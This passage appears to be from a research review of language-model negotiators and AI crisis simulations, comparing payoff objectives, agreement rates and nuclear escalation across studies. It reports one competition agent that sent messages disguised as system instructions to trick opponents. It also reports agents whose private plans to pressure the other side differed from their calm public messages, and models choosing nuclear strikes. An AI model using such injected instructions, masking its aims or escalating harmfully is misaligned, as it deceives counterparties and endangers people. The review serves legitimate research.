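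A language model may also fail to treat a harmless failure like a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps of their method partly because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper offers an approach that doesn't require a model to treat a harmless failure as harmful. In their version of Chicken, two players get −9 each if neither swerves, 5 and 1 if only one does, and 3 each if both do. By combining payments with an option that neither would normally use, the players can change these payoffs to −2 each, 5 and 3, and 4 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are the same as before and no payoff is lower. However, a clash must still be harmful, or it would no longer deter either player.

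### What evidence would settle the question

Current negotiators may not exploit everything they know. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, giving the seller a list of the buyer's priorities did not improve the seller's score. But the list did not show how badly the buyer wanted to avoid a breakdown, which is what B uses to exploit A's penalty.

A direct test would give one negotiator a conflict penalty and tell its opponents either nothing, the truth, or something false about its objective. If shares changed only when opponents received a description, that would show that disclosure matters. If shares also changed over repeated negotiations with opponents who were told nothing, hiding the objective would offer little protection. Scores in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.2. With that much variation, reliably detecting a change of 0.05, the loss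 in the territory example, would take roughly 250 negotiations in each condition.

Researchers would also have to let the principals choose the instructions. They could pay people according to the true payoffs in the Chicken table, let them set their negotiators' no-deal values, and have them play the same opponents repeatedly. Exploitation would show up as one side regularly getting 0.65 or 0.55 while the other gave way, and mutual toughness as frequent wars. Researchers could then replace war with an even split to test whether people demand more when failing to agree is less dangerous. Some participants should face an opponent who unexpectedly withdraws from the even-split arrangement, because higher demands would do the most damage in that case.

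## Do payoff-seeking negotiators reach fewer agreements?

In the territory example, a payoff maximiser reaches a settlement 62.5% of the time, and a negotiator that seeks only agreement always reaches one. Some bargaining experiments have found a wider gap. In others, agents instructed to maximise their own payoff almost never failed to agree. The results depend heavily on the opponent and on what the researchers changed along with the objective.

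### Training an agent on its own score

In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues published *Deal or No Deal?*, an early test of negotiators that bargain in ordinary language. Two parties had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, totaling 10 points. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They then trained a second version to raise its own score by bargaining with the imitator, and had it simulate how the conversation might end before choosing each reply.

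| Agent and opponent | Agreement rate | Agent's score per deal | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator against imitator | 87.9% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Score-seeker against imitator | 94.4% | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Imitator against people | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Score-seeker against people | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

Pursuing a higher score made agreement more likely against the imitator and much less likely against people. Lewis and colleagues noted that people often preferred getting nothing to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and the simulated partner used in training did not reproduce this behavior well. The score-seeker's better terms almost exactly made up for the deals it lost. If it had received 3 points for a failed negotiation instead of zero, it would have averaged 5.9 against people, compared with 5.4 for the imitator.

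A third version had no extra training but also chose replies to raise its own score, by simulating the rest of the conversation. It reached agreement with people 72.1% of the time, and its average score of 5.2 was the highest of any version. An agent can therefore pursue its own payoff and still reach agreement with more people than the fully trained one did.

A year later, He He and colleagues compared different rewards in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. Their agents haggled over second-hand goods and were rewarded for either a good price for themselves, an equal outcome for both sides or a long conversation. The researchers separated the decision about what to do, such as proposing $50, from the choice of words. Without this separation, the reward acts on every word and can change how an agent talks as well as what it pursues, which makes objectives harder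 to compare. They also warned that training agents without it tended to produce degenerate dialogue.

*Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus and colleagues, 2008) tested software that bargained with people over a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, in which either side could opt out. Both sides knew each other's payoffs, so the software could work out which terms its opponent ought to prefer to opting out. That removes the uncertainty behind every war in the territory example, but a person may still reject a profitable deal out of annoyance, as Lewis's participants seem to have done. The software had only one objective, so the experiment can't show whether a different one would have led fewer people to opt out.

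### Aggressive and fair agents on the road

The widest gap between objectives comes from the experiment in which language models divide a road between self-driving cars and cars with human drivers. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) reports 1,080 trials in which Gemma3-12B, a small model from Google, played both sides. Aggressive agents sought as much road as possible for their own side, and fair agents sought a division that was fair to both. The trials covered 45 mixes of traffic, with and without the background knowledge about traffic.

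| Which agents were fair | Agreement rate with traffic knowledge | Agreement rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Only the human drivers' agent | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Both | 99.3% | 100% |

When only the self-driving cars' agent was fair, about 85% of trials across the two conditions ended in agreement. Each figure in the table comes from 135 trials, so chance can't explain the gap between 30% and 99%.

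It is harder to attribute this to the objective, because the prompts gave the agents a temperament as well as an aim. The prompts for aggressive agents described their side as "self-interested, assertive, and willing to bargain aggressively", while those for fair agents described theirs as generally less aggressive. An agent could seek as much road as possible while staying patient and polite, but the experiment included no such agent.

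The prompts for the two mixed pairings also differed in wording. When only the human drivers' agent was fair, its opponent was told to take as much road as possible "even if this harms Human-driven Vehicles". In the opposite pairing, the aggressive agent's prompt mentioned only a smaller share for the other side. The harsher wording may partly explain why agents in the first pairing agreed less often.

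One failed negotiation shows that aggression can lower an agent's own payoff. Self-driving cars greatly outnumbered human-driven ones, so if talks failed, the fallback formula would give self-driving cars 78% of the road and human drivers 22%. Over five rounds, the self-driving cars' agent lowered its claim from 85% to 65%, while the human drivers' agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%. In the last round, the human drivers' agent could see the 65% claim before it replied. It could have claimed the remaining 35% and reached a deal, but it claimed 50%, so the talks failed and its side got 22%.

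At least in this trial, the talks failed because an agent was bad at pursuing its payoff. Both agents had the fallback formula in their instructions, so a competent payoff maximiser would have taken the 0.35. The self-driving cars got more from the breakdown than their agent had been asking for.

Failing to agree also did less harm than it would in a dispute between states. The value of each side's share fell by 10% for every round after the first, so two sides that fell back on the formula after five rounds got about two-thirds of the value of an immediate agreement. But an agreement in the fifth round lost just as much value to delay, so by then an agent had no reason to accept less than the formula would give it.

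### Rising demands

Zhou and colleagues record "conflict escalation" when one agent pressures the other or dismisses its position, and the other responds by raising its claim. This happened at least once in each of the 330 trials that broke down, but in only 20 of the 750 that ended in agreement.

The contrast is less informative than it looks because talks that failed always ran for five rounds, while many talks that reached agreement ended sooner and gave the agents fewer chances to escalate. Agreement also requires the two claims to add up to no more than the whole road, so an agent that raises its claim makes a breakdown more likely almost by definition. Zhou and colleagues call the association descriptive, not causal.

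They report escalation separately for agreements and breakdowns but not for each objective, though their totals still give bounds for each objective. Pairs of aggressive agents failed to agree in 187 of 270 trials, and every failure included escalation, so at least 69% of their trials included it. Pairs of fair agents failed only once. Even if all 20 agreements with escalation were theirs, at most 8% of their trials included it. The aggressive prompts therefore led to more escalation, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the aim, the temperament or the extra rounds.

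Harsh words mattered less than rising claims. After one agent pressed the other to change its position, the other pressed back about as often in talks that succeeded (43%) as in talks that failed (42%). But the agent being pressed lowered its own claim 52% of the time in successful talks and only 24% in failed ones.

### Payoff maximisers that nearly always agree

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, told each agent to maximise its own profit and found almost no breakdowns. A seller made a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resold it for $60. They negotiated over the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the seller thought the two were equally likely. Profits were discounted for every round of delay, and if the agents had no deal after ten rounds, both got nothing.

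In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, nine models bargained with copies of themselves and reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Liang and Xu compared them with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after each offer. Negotiators in that equilibrium always agree, after an average of 1.25 rounds, compared with 2.98 for the models.

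The models' hard bargaining therefore delayed deals instead of preventing them. The models captured 95.4% of the available profit before discounting for delay, but only 66.2% after discounting, compared with 96.4% for the equilibrium. A researcher who looked only at the agreement rate would have missed nearly all of this loss.

Several features of the supply-chain experiment favoured agreement. Every negotiation had room for a profitable contract, failure was worth zero, and the agents had ten rounds to find a deal. The prompts also explained how to calculate profit, whereas an aggressive agent on the road was told only to get as much as possible. The road model's small size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even the weakest group of models in the supply-chain experiment agreed 96.8% of the time.

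The three weakest models made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, despite an instruction never to accept a loss. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. The three strongest models never did, and they reached agreement every time.

Liang and Xu also come close to a clean test of changing an objective, because they varied one number in it, the discount factor. This is how much a dollar of profit is worth to an agent if the deal takes one more round: 90 cents with a factor of 0.9, or 40 cents with a factor of 0.4.

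| Discount factors | Agreement rate | Buyer's share of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 98.9% | 70.9% |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 99.3% | 40.2% |

Making the buyer patient and the seller impatient moved about 31% of the profit from the seller to the buyer and had almost no effect on the agreement rate. Both sides could see both discount factors, so the impatient side may have done worse because of its own objective, because its opponent knew that objective, or both. A firm could exploit this effect by giving its negotiator a higher discount factor than its real cost of waiting justifies, much as Schelling's buyer used a bet to make himself stubborn.

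The choice of model had an effect of similar size. With the same instructions, buyers got 40% of the profit on average when both sides used OpenAI models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers who gave a selfish objective to a Qwen buyer and a fair one to an OpenAI buyer could easily mistake a difference between models for a difference between objectives.

A tougher negotiator did not necessarily lose deals either. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when the two swapped roles. GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer on average, but both pairings reached agreement every time.

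### Friendly agents with selfish aims

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of manners on a much larger scale, through a competition organised by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents bargained with one another over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning how friendly and sympathetic the agent was told to be. The researchers also studied dominance. The early report covers about 120,000 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, the final version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, covers 182,812 negotiations and instructions from 286 people.

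In the early report, warm agents reached deals significantly more often than cold ones. They also earned more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more. Warmth seems to have helped mainly by preventing negotiations from ending without a deal.

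Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they also settled harder cases, not because they gave more away. Suppose a cold agent closes five easy deals and gets 60 points from each. A warm agent gets the same 60 points from those five and closes three harder deals for 30 points each. The warm agent's average per deal is about 49, even though it did at least as well as the cold agent in all eight negotiations. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare warm and cold agents on the same cases, including the ones that only the warm agents settled.

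Warmth is a style of bargaining, so this does not by itself show that an objective should value agreement or fairness. A press release on the final version, published by GlobeNewswire (2026), describes two agents that pursued their own advantage. One, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. The other, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and listen carefully, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached deals easily and did well.

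The reverse combination is also possible. A negotiator whose only objective is to close a deal might send a cold message, such as "These are our standard terms. Sign by Friday," even though it would accept almost any counteroffer.

The road experiment provides more evidence that agents' words are a poor guide to their aims. Each agent wrote a private note before its public message, and the researchers classified the attitude in each. The attitudes matched in only 44.5% of 4,958 turns. Sometimes an agent's note described a plan to pressure the other side while its message calmly gave reasons for its claim. In about 80% of those cases, its public claim equaled its private target. The notes are only text that the model generated, so they may not reveal how it chose its claims, but they show that a model can soften its language without reducing its demand.

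The competition's results are correlations, and participants who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. The winning agent prepared for each negotiation by analysing its role, working out how much each issue mattered and setting limits for walking away. Another successful agent sent messages disguised as system instructions to trick opponents into revealing their best offers. Both methods can raise an agent's payoff without making it less likely to agree.

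### When several parties must agree

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave agents aims that differed more directly. Five parties negotiated over the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal needed four votes. Some agents counted any deal as a success if it was worth more to them than no deal and protected their main priorities. Hard bargainers held out for more until they had evidence that the others were unlikely to offer it. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail, and if it voted against a deal, the deal needed the votes of all four others.

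Every negotiation had at least one possible deal that was good enough for the four honest parties. Hard bargainers still rejected 67% to 81% of the proposals that met their own no-deal values. We might expect groups with fewer hard bargainers to agree more often.

| Model | Agreement rate with two hard bargainers | Agreement rate with one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.5% | 45.5% |

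The agreement rate fell for Gemini and rose slightly for Grok. But the two kinds of group negotiated over different projects with different payoffs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a hard bargainer. The second set of projects may have been harder to agree on.

Another part of the experiment changed what the agents knew but not their objectives. After each negotiation, agents scored how much they trusted the others. With those scores and advice on how to use them, Grok's agreement rate in groups with one hard bargainer rose from 45.5% to 68.5%. The hard bargainers remained hard bargainers but rejected fewer acceptable proposals. A low agreement rate may therefore result from how agents use information as well as from their objective.

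High agreement rates sometimes came with bad deals. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4-mini reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, but in 67.8% of those deals at least one party accepted less than it would have got with no deal.

Mediation also raises the question of whether accepting a deal really ends the dispute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built more than 14,000 simulated mediations from 330 real civil disputes in China. They gave each party one of five styles, defined by how strongly it pursues its own concerns and how far it tries to satisfy the other side's. For example, a competing party puts its own interests first, while an accommodating one puts the other side's first.

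Chen and colleagues count a mediation as successful only if every party accepts the final proposal. They separately measure how satisfied the parties are, how far they agree on the main issues, and how likely the dispute is to end up in court. They report cases of "surface-level consensus", so an accepted proposal may not have resolved the dispute. The risk of litigation is a more useful measure of escalation than a rising demand, because going to court imposes real costs. But a language model estimates that risk from the conversation, and the parties' styles combine aims with behaviour. For instance, parties with the competing style often try to dominate the others as well as putting themselves first.

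### Agreement, payoff and escalation

The experiments give no general reason to expect payoff-seeking negotiators to reach fewer agreements. Lewis's score-seeker lost deals with people, and the aggressive agents on the road lost deals with each other. But selfish agents in the supply chain nearly always agreed when they had a clear formula for profit and would earn nothing if talks failed. Agreement rates seem to fall most when an agent presses opponents who would rather lose money than give in, or when it ignores what its own side will lose if talks fail.

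The evidence on payoffs is stronger in one respect, because changing a number in the objective in the supply-chain experiment caused a large shift in who got the profit. But the evidence does not show that principals do better with an objective other than maximising payoff. The warm agents in the MIT competition earned more in some negotiations, though a principal could get that benefit by asking for a friendly payoff maximiser.

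Much less is known about escalation. The road experiment links aggressive instructions to rising demands, but none of these experiments let an agent choose between walking away peacefully and seriously harming the other side. Simulations of military crises include that choice.

### An experiment to isolate the objective

The territory example would be a good test because each objective has a different best demand. A language model could bargain for State A, and a fixed program could decide for B. After four rounds of messages, A's negotiator would make a final demand, which B would accept or refuse by the same rule as before. If B's messages contained no information about its cost of fighting, a negotiator that followed its instructions perfectly would produce these results.

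| Objective | Demand | Agreement rate | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise A's payoff | 0.65 | 62.5% | 0.556 |
| The same, with a conflict penalty of 0.1 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.550 |
| Split the gain from peace equally, assuming B's cost is average | 0.55 | 87.5% | 0.531 |
| Secure agreement, then get the best terms for A | 0.50 | 100% | 0.500 |

Every negotiator would have the same information about payoffs, and their instructions would differ only in objective and tone. Half of the negotiators with each objective would be told to be friendly, and half to be blunt. If the objective affected their demands but tone did not, the researchers could rule out temperament as the explanation.

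To measure escalation fairly, B would send the same hostile message in the second round of every negotiation, and A's negotiator would state a provisional demand before and after it. A deal could not end the talks early, so every negotiator would have the same opportunity to respond. A refusal would lead to war in half of the trials and to a court case with the same payoffs for both states in the other half. Only the negotiator with a conflict penalty would have a reason to treat war and court differently, so any difference in the other negotiators' behavior would come from the model's associations with war.

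The researchers should also check that each model understands its objective by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes before the talks begin. Ordinary code should then record the final demand and determine whether there was a deal. Errors in detecting deals can distort comparisons between models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) corrected errors in the software that detected agreements and found a much smaller gap between two models' success rates than in their first count, with one at about 97% and the other at 93.3%.

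Four objectives, two tones and two consequences of refusal would give 16 conditions. About 210 negotiations per condition would be enough to reliably distinguish agreement rates of 62.5% and 75%. Detecting the corresponding difference of 0.006 in A's payoff from the outcomes alone would take more than 4,000 per condition, because a few lucky acceptances could hide it. The researchers could avoid this problem by calculating each demand's expected payoff from B's known rule.

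They should then repeat the experiment with people deciding for B. Unlike a fixed program, a person might refuse a good offer out of dislike for the negotiator, and Lewis's results show how misleading a compliant opponent can be.

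## Do objectives or model tendencies drive escalation in crisis simulations?

In a crisis simulation, a language model can mobilise an army or launch a missile, as well as raise its demand or walk away. Models playing national leaders have often taken such military action. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the objectives the game gives its players cause this escalation. The paper responds to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the text that models learn from. In the passage it quotes, they call that text "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and say it contains relatively little reasoning about de-escalation.

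A government that wanted to use such software would need to know which explanation is right. If objectives cause the escalation, better instructions should reduce it. If training causes it, the same instructions could be safe with one model and dangerous with another.

### Three games and one new instruction

League and Dawson had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version of the game, the players set their own agendas. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

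New weapons did not lead to nuclear use, but a new instruction did. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they warn that so few runs can't decide between the two explanations. Their game also differed in at least two ways from Payne's, in which models used nuclear weapons nearly every time. League and Dawson's players had no assigned goals in the first two versions, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

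More runs of the same three games would not settle the dispute, because both explanations predict the third result. A model trained mostly on text about coercion is likely to coerce when someone tells it to get its way. The objective could also explain the result, because "on its terms", like "win", leaves out how bad a war would be. A better test would give Red an equally ambitious aim and state how bad nuclear war would be. If Red still launched its weapons, the objective would be a poor explanation.

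### The first large simulation

Much of this research builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In its simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries as they interacted for 14 days. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored by severity.

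| Type of action | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Starting peace negotiations | −2 |
| Status quo | Waiting | 0 |
| Posturing | Forming an alliance | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Publicly criticising another country | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Invading | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Launching a tactical nuclear strike | 60 |

All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without an attack. No model's escalation score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days.

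The escalation score is a rough guide to danger. Criticising a rival in public adds 12 points, the same as a cyberattack on its critical infrastructure, and it takes two rounds of peace negotiations to offset one alliance. Countries that take more actions also tend to score higher. In the scenario without an initial attack, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, because GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions. But GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear actions, while Llama-2-Chat took about six violent actions per simulation and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

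The clearest evidence for model tendencies comes from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions in the same scenario were nuclear. It had the same goals and available actions as GPT-4, but it was given a shorter record of earlier moves.

That comparison shows that training affects escalation, but it doesn't show that books on strategy cause it. When GPT-4-Base had to explain its choices, it once reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*, and another time it justified a full nuclear attack with "I just want to have peace in the world." These explanations look more like the output of a model that doesn't reliably do the task than like Cold War doctrine.

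Rivera and colleagues had already proposed an explanation like Panda and Reddie's. They pointed out that international relations scholars seem to write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and they said the explanation needed testing.

The study also included a small test of whether objectives drive escalation, in which the countries' goals were removed. The average escalation score did not change significantly for the three models tested. GPT-3.5 took a significantly smaller share of violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not, but they had taken so few to begin with that there was little room for a decrease. The prompts apparently still included ratings of each country's aggression and willingness to use force, so the models still had a character to play without the goals.

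### What counted as winning in Payne's games

Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The models read descriptions of the 30 options but not the numbers assigned to them, which ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

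At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threatening strategic strikes, such as attacks on major cities. The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
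| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. Payne's simulation included random accidents that moved a nuclear-level action one to three steps up the ladder. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic attacks, and Gemini launched the only deliberate one.

De-escalation was rare and limited. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. Payne gives the rate after actual nuclear use as 18% in his main text but as 4 of 28 cases, or 14%, in an appendix.

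Payne's rules explain some of this. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so a state that made concessions while its opponent attacked would lose ground. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Fighting wore down both armies, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not count against the winner. Every player was therefore in much the same position as a leader who bears none of the damage from a war.

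Another rule rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. Until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy the other's cities gained no more territory than threatening its armed forces. After that, the threat against cities had its full effect on territory.

Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, with territory as a rough measure of it, but did not code this as an explicit objective. The scenarios added reasons to escalate. One told each leader that allies would defect if it backed down, and another said that success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent struck. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same models would do with a neutral briefing and a game that allowed a compromise.

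An earlier project showed that changing how players win can change how they behave. In ordinary Diplomacy, one player's gain in territory is another's loss. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi et al., 2023) changed the rules so that players also earned points by keeping fewer armies and fleets than their territory could support. Each player tried to maximise its own points instead of conquering the board. The best models of the time achieved high combined scores, though other players could exploit them. This supports League and Dawson's suggestion, but the models may have kept the peace simply because the new rules rewarded it.

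The rules do not fully explain Payne's results, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. These three games all used the scenario about allies.

| Players | Highest action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threatening to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |

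Each pairing played only one game, so chance could account for some of the contrast. But it is hard to attribute a nuclear exchange between two models to the objective when another pair with the same briefing played 40 turns without one.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its behaviour also changed between the two settings, while the other two models behaved much the same in both.

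| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |

On Payne's ladder, 80 is a full-scale conventional assault and 175 is moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games. It also faced harder opponents in those games. Three of the four were against Claude, which won every open-ended game it played against another model.

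Payne infers that GPT-5.2 initially put avoiding escalation above winning, which was not the objective he had assumed. In one game it wrote that it aimed to recover its lost territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". He suspects the cause is training on human ratings, which rewards a model for answers people find helpful and harmless. On this account, the training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but the prospect of certain defeat overcame its reluctance. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

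GPT-5.2 might instead have misjudged its opponents. It underestimated their aggression by an average of 43 points on the ladder, and a model playing to win will also hold back if it predicts that the other side will. Payne's best evidence against this is that GPT-5.2 often recognised that it was losing and still responded mildly. When models recognised that they were behind and escalated in open-ended games, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 318, compared with more than 410 for the others. That favours his interpretation, although a player can recognise that it is losing and still underestimate how aggressive its opponent will be on the next turn.

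A deadline can also change the best move for a player whose objective stays the same. In Payne's scenario about mineral rights, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a state slightly behind on the last turn has a 30% chance of catching up if it uses a nuclear weapon. Striking is then worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0, so the state should strike unless it puts the harm of nuclear use above 0.3. With ten turns left, it could look for a less harmful way to catch up. GPT-5.2 reasoned much like this in one game. It noted that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

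A moderate, fixed aversion to nuclear war could therefore explain both GPT-5.2's restraint and its ruthlessness. If so, a negotiator's good behaviour in a test without a deadline is weak evidence of what it would do on the last day of an ultimatum.

However, Payne notes that his comparison doesn't isolate the deadline. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, some of them more alarming. In one, the leader faced the overthrow of the government and read that "all options must be considered". Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the game did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. This is the closest he comes to changing only the deadline, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

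### Prompts and randomness

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's scenario without an initial attack and kept the countries' goals the same. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its prompt or its temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. They ran each version ten times.

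| Change | Mean escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 |
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 |
| Asking for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Asking for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 |
| Lowering the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Lowering the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 |

Asking the model for thoughts on de-escalation cut the escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, though the request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The countries kept their old goals, but the model had to write about reducing risk before acting on them, which comes close to giving it a second objective.

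The effect of temperature is harder to attribute to either objectives or model tendencies, because lowering it nearly halved the escalation score without changing the goals, the available actions or anything the model had learned. Violent actions fell by more than 80%. Presumably, many of the violent actions at the higher setting had a low probability and were chosen only because of the added randomness. Some of the escalation in these simulations may therefore reflect randomness more than strategy, and a government could remove it by lowering the temperature.

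Randomness doesn't fully explain why some models escalate more than others. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 scenarios with the temperature set to zero, which minimizes randomness in the models' outputs. Llama 3.1 8B still escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one scenario is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since, as they acknowledge, they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that surrendered everything could get an excellent escalation score. Their measure would also score a prompt that made country A demand half the territory the same as one that made it demand nothing, since both remove the risk of war.

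### The same ranking of outcomes with and without war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced the crisis to a single choice. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual peace is the next best outcome, then mutual attack, and the worst is doing nothing while the other attacks. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 20 times with each of four models.

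| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| The same, with three players and no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players, known length of ten periods | 100% |

All the two-player versions had the same ranking of outcomes, so the ranking can't explain why some led to more wars than others. A known end makes peace hard to sustain because in the tenth and last period there is no future cooperation to protect, and attacking is better whatever the other player does. Both players can foresee this, so keeping the peace in the ninth period can't secure peace in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Gemini and GPT-5 gave this argument in their private reasoning, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end went to war immediately.

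The models differed greatly when they didn't know how long the game would last. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the basic version, while GPT-5 must have done so in at least 17 of its 20 basic games, because it kept the peace in only three of its 80 games across all versions. But when Chupilkin told the models the length, every game ended in war, including all of Sonnet's.

Part of the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5 may come from an ambiguous objective. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes but gave them no numbers, to avoid an arbitrary scale. Suppose they are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst. If only one period matters, attacking always earns a player 1 point more than holding back. If points add up across periods and peace would last ten periods, peace is worth 20 points and an attack at most 3. A player with even a 10% chance of facing a peaceful opponent would then expect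 2 points from holding back and 1.2 from attacking. GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst outcome and Sonnet wrote about a continuing stream of peaceful periods, both of which are reasonable readings of the ranking.

The result for communication is also less encouraging for negotiators than it first appears, because almost all of the fall in wars came before anyone had read a message. Players could read each other's messages only in the next period, yet 51 wars began in the first period of the basic version, compared with 33 of the 34 wars in the version with communication. Chupilkin attributes the fall to signalling and reciprocity, but the prospect of communicating, or just the mention of it in the prompt, seems to have made the models more peaceful. It is unclear whether their messages then helped to keep the peace, because even without messages, only one game that survived the first period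 ended in war.

### From simulated crises to real diplomacy

A fixed menu of actions can make models look aggressive. Of Payne's 30 options, 21 escalate and only eight are concessions. Choosing at random from Rivera's 27 actions would score about 12 points per action, so a positive score alone does not show a tendency to escalate. Still, a random player in Payne's games would have chosen a concession more than a quarter of the time, and the models never did. Letting models write their own moves avoids a lopsided menu, but then someone has to judge how escalatory each move is.

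A bigger limitation for studying negotiation is that players in the Payne, Rivera and Chupilkin studies could not sign a settlement, so the studies could not test whether a model was good at finding terms both sides would accept. Payne's games could end only in a decisive lead, a surrender, mutual nuclear destruction or the last turn. Rivera's countries could start peace negotiations, but this directly added only one point each to their political stability and international standing, while a full nuclear attack added eight points to the attacker's territory.

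The choice of model also limits how far the results apply to current software. Rivera's models date from 2023, Mistral-7B was small even when Elbaum and Panter tested it, and newer models have since replaced Payne's. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor. In Rivera's simulation, GPT-3.5 was among the most aggressive models, while its successor, GPT-4, took the fewest violent actions.

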